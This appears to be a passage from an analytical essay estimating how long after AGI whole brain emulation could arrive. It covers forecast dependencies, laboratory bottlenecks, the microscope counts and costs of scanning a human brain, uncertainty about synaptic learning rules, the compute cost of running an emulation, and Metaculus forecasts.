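When an uploading forecast depends on an AGI date, any error in the AGI date carries over to the uploading date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing AI 2027. Between December 2025 and April 2026, his date for an Automated Coder moved earlier by about a year and a half. An uploading date tied to either milestone would have moved with it, even with no new findings in neuroscience.

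The second part matters just as much.

| AGI arrives | Emulation 1 year later | Emulation 5 years later | Emulation 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2033 | 2048 |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2040 | 2055 |
| 2047 | 2048 | 2052 | 2067 |

Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and it does not assume AGI. If emulation took 20 years after AGI, even AGI in 2028 would lead to emulation only in 2048, which is no earlier.

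### Computer work and laboratory work

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, tries to estimate the delay. The author relied on Claude for many of the calculations and calls them rough.

| Step | Could AI make it much faster? | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading neurons | Yes | Computing and storage |
| Fitting models and designing experiments | Yes | Waiting for laboratory results |
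| Fixing, slicing, staining and expanding tissue | Hardly | Chemistry, which takes several weeks |
| Imaging | Only by building more microscopes | Number of microscopes |
| Growing neurons for experiments | No | One to three months per batch |
| Testing emulations against real animals | Partly | Weeks to months per round |

Automating proofreading would save the most. Experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. The memo assumes that AGI would make this work almost free.

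The laboratory work has to happen mostly in sequence. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The total is 7 to 20 months, and djbinder considers more than a year realistic.

That schedule allows for only one or two rounds of testing on mice. Schons reports in Asimov Press that the Harvard, Janelia and Google team needed hundreds of attempts before it managed to both record and scan the same zebrafish larva. AI might avoid many of those failures, but ten extra two-month rounds would add 20 months.

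Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply along the whole chain of laboratory steps, partly because of chemistry and physics, but also because the work relies on skills that people take years to learn, the equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. A new discovery could also add to the list of things to measure. The memo quotes this passage and agrees with it for the years before AGI. But Schons was writing about AI progress in general, while djbinder imagines superintelligent AI with about $10 billion to spend on equipment.

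Whether mind uploading would follow advanced AI by one year or by decades depends on how much of the remaining work is laboratory time that nobody can shorten or run in parallel. If emulation would otherwise take 20 years and a quarter of that is such laboratory time, even infinitely fast AI would leave a wait of five years. For AI to cut the wait to one year, the share would have to be at most 5%.

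### Scanning one human brain

The memo's calculation for electron microscopes starts with a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres per voxel, it contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, and a fast machine records about 200 million a second:

- Mouse: 5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 microscope-years
- Human, with 2,400 times the volume: 80 × 2,400 = about 190,000 microscope-years

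The memo's mouse figure is an estimate, close to Wellcome's 100 microscope-years, although the memo describes it as if somebody had already done such a scan. The memo also uses the top of the range for imaging speed. At 100 million voxels a second, both results would double.

If each microscope lasted four years, the human scan would need about 48,000 of them. At $0.5–10 million each, plus the same amount again for maintenance, they would cost between $48 billion and $950 billion. djbinder settles on roughly $100 billion, which is near the bottom of that range but matches Schons's extrapolation.

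Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. LICONN, one of the most advanced versions, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. That is about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another kind of microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster, though not sharply enough to trace neurons. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the scan would take:

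900,000 / 56 = about 16,000 microscope-years

With 16,000 instruments, the scan would take a year. At $175,000–250,000 each, the instruments would cost $2.8–4 billion, and preparing the tissue would take another 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers or equivalent robots. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 instruments, but manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. A four-year scan could use 4,000 instruments, which would cost about $1 billion.

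| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a human brain | 1.2 million mm³ | Measured |
| Speed of expansion microscopy | 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours | Measured on one tiny sample |
| Gain from faster optics | 56-fold | Guess; nobody has combined it with the necessary resolution |
| Price per instrument | $175,000–250,000 | Existing, less sharp model |
| Rounds of staining | One | Guess |
| Tracing and proofreading | Almost free | Guess about future AI |

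The low price depends almost entirely on the 56-fold gain. Without it, a four-year scan would need 225,000 microscopes, which would cost about $68 billion at $300,000 each. Scaling up Payne's price for a mouse gives a similar figure.

The number of staining rounds could matter nearly as much. Each round reveals four to six kinds of protein, so the 20 kinds that current methods can manage would take four or five rounds. If researchers had to image the whole brain after every round, the scan would need 64,000 to 80,000 microscope-years. Schons suggests that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, more than any method the memo considers can provide.

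Storing the images in the cloud would add about $2.4 billion a year to the cost, since they would fill 10 million terabytes even after 100-fold compression. The memo's appendices, which Claude wrote, also contain some large errors. One gives the width of an expanded one-millimetre block as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6, which overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. This does not affect the estimate of 16,000 microscopes, but it suggests that nobody has checked the details very carefully.

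### The rules of learning

The memo calls the rules by which synapses change over hours and days "the critical uncertainty". Small chemical differences can affect these rules. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble the original person at first and then drift, like somebody on long-term medication. djbinder suggests that in the worst case the emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane".

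To find the rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is more than the optimistic estimate for the scan. Nobody knows whether the number needed is closer to a million or a hundred million.

AI could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. At present each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though it records every moment rather than only the last. AI could help more with simulations than with experiments on real neurons, because better algorithms would make simulations cheaper but would not make neurons grow faster. Researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results against.

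Most of this cost might arise only once. If people differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules, later emulations could reuse the rules with a new scan.

### Whether AI could find a better way to scan

A superintelligent AI might use a method other than imaging brain slices under microscopes. Kurzweil expects tiny robots to copy the brain from inside, and the scenario in *AI 2027* also seems to need a new method. Scanning eight billion brains at 16,000 microscope-years each would take about 130 trillion microscope-years. Even the scenario's enormous robot economy would struggle to do that within months unless it had a far faster technique or stored much cruder copies.

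djbinder is sceptical of such techniques because the necessary information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across. In a living brain, optical methods cannot reach deep enough, and MRI is thousands of times too coarse. X-rays can image fixed tissue at better than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far only in pieces tens of micrometres wide, and a human brain would take millions of years at current speeds. Another approach gives every neuron a DNA barcode and reads the wiring by sequencing. It would require a virus to infect all 86 billion neurons of a living person, and it would miss much of the chemistry.

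These are good reasons to doubt the methods people have thought of so far. They are weaker evidence against methods that only a superintelligence would think of, and the memo's research on tiny robots was, by its own account, not very thorough. But a forecaster who relies on an unknown method has no basis for choosing 2028 over 2050.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. It starts from the five-compartment model, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and roughly doubles this to include lasting plasticity. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives and using 16-bit numbers would then cut the computation about 50-fold, to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Some 5,000 chips could do this computation, but storage would take around 40,000, because the synapses would fill about 3,500 terabytes and each chip holds 0.08 terabytes.

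| Case | Weak synapses left out | Chips | Cost per hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | Some | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Most | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The two cheaper cases depend on leaving out weak synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Omitting them might be acceptable in a model of a generic brain but could erase some of what makes an individual brain distinctive.

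The emulation would run at up to about five times human speed. In the central case, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, the cost of an emulation running at human speed would fall to $200 an hour after about 15 years. The fall would probably take longer, because the cost depends on memory, which has improved more slowly than processing. By then the emulation would also have to compete with AI systems designed for the same work, which do not have to reproduce a brain.

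### Which is likely to come first

Hanson's 1994 scenario, in which uploads arrive before anyone can program human-level intelligence, now looks very unlikely. Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that around 2000, uploads and machines able to pass the Turing test seemed equally remote, and only the machines now exist. In the story *Lena*, uploaded people do jobs such as translating and writing reports. Language models already do both for a tiny fraction of what an emulation would cost.

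On Metaculus, 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that brain emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The forecast on a separate question, whether uploading would come before AGI, was also 1%. The 1% figure is older, but there is little reason to raise it, because AI has advanced quickly since then and researchers still have no validated emulation of any animal.

Forecasters can agree that AGI will come first and still disagree about how long uploading would take to follow. Prediction markets centre on the 2030s for AGI, whereas the Metaculus median for a full human emulation was 2073. If those forecasters expected AGI to deliver uploading within a year or two, the dates should be much closer together. They may expect slow laboratory work, or they may doubt that anyone will pay for it. Getting people's labour is one of the main commercial reasons to emulate them,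 and AGI would remove it. The scan would also kill the person being copied, so the people who still wanted it would mostly be those hoping to survive in some form. Forecasters' median estimate for the number of people uploaded in the busiest five years, if emulation succeeds by 2100, was about 75,000, with a range from 302 to 15.7 million.
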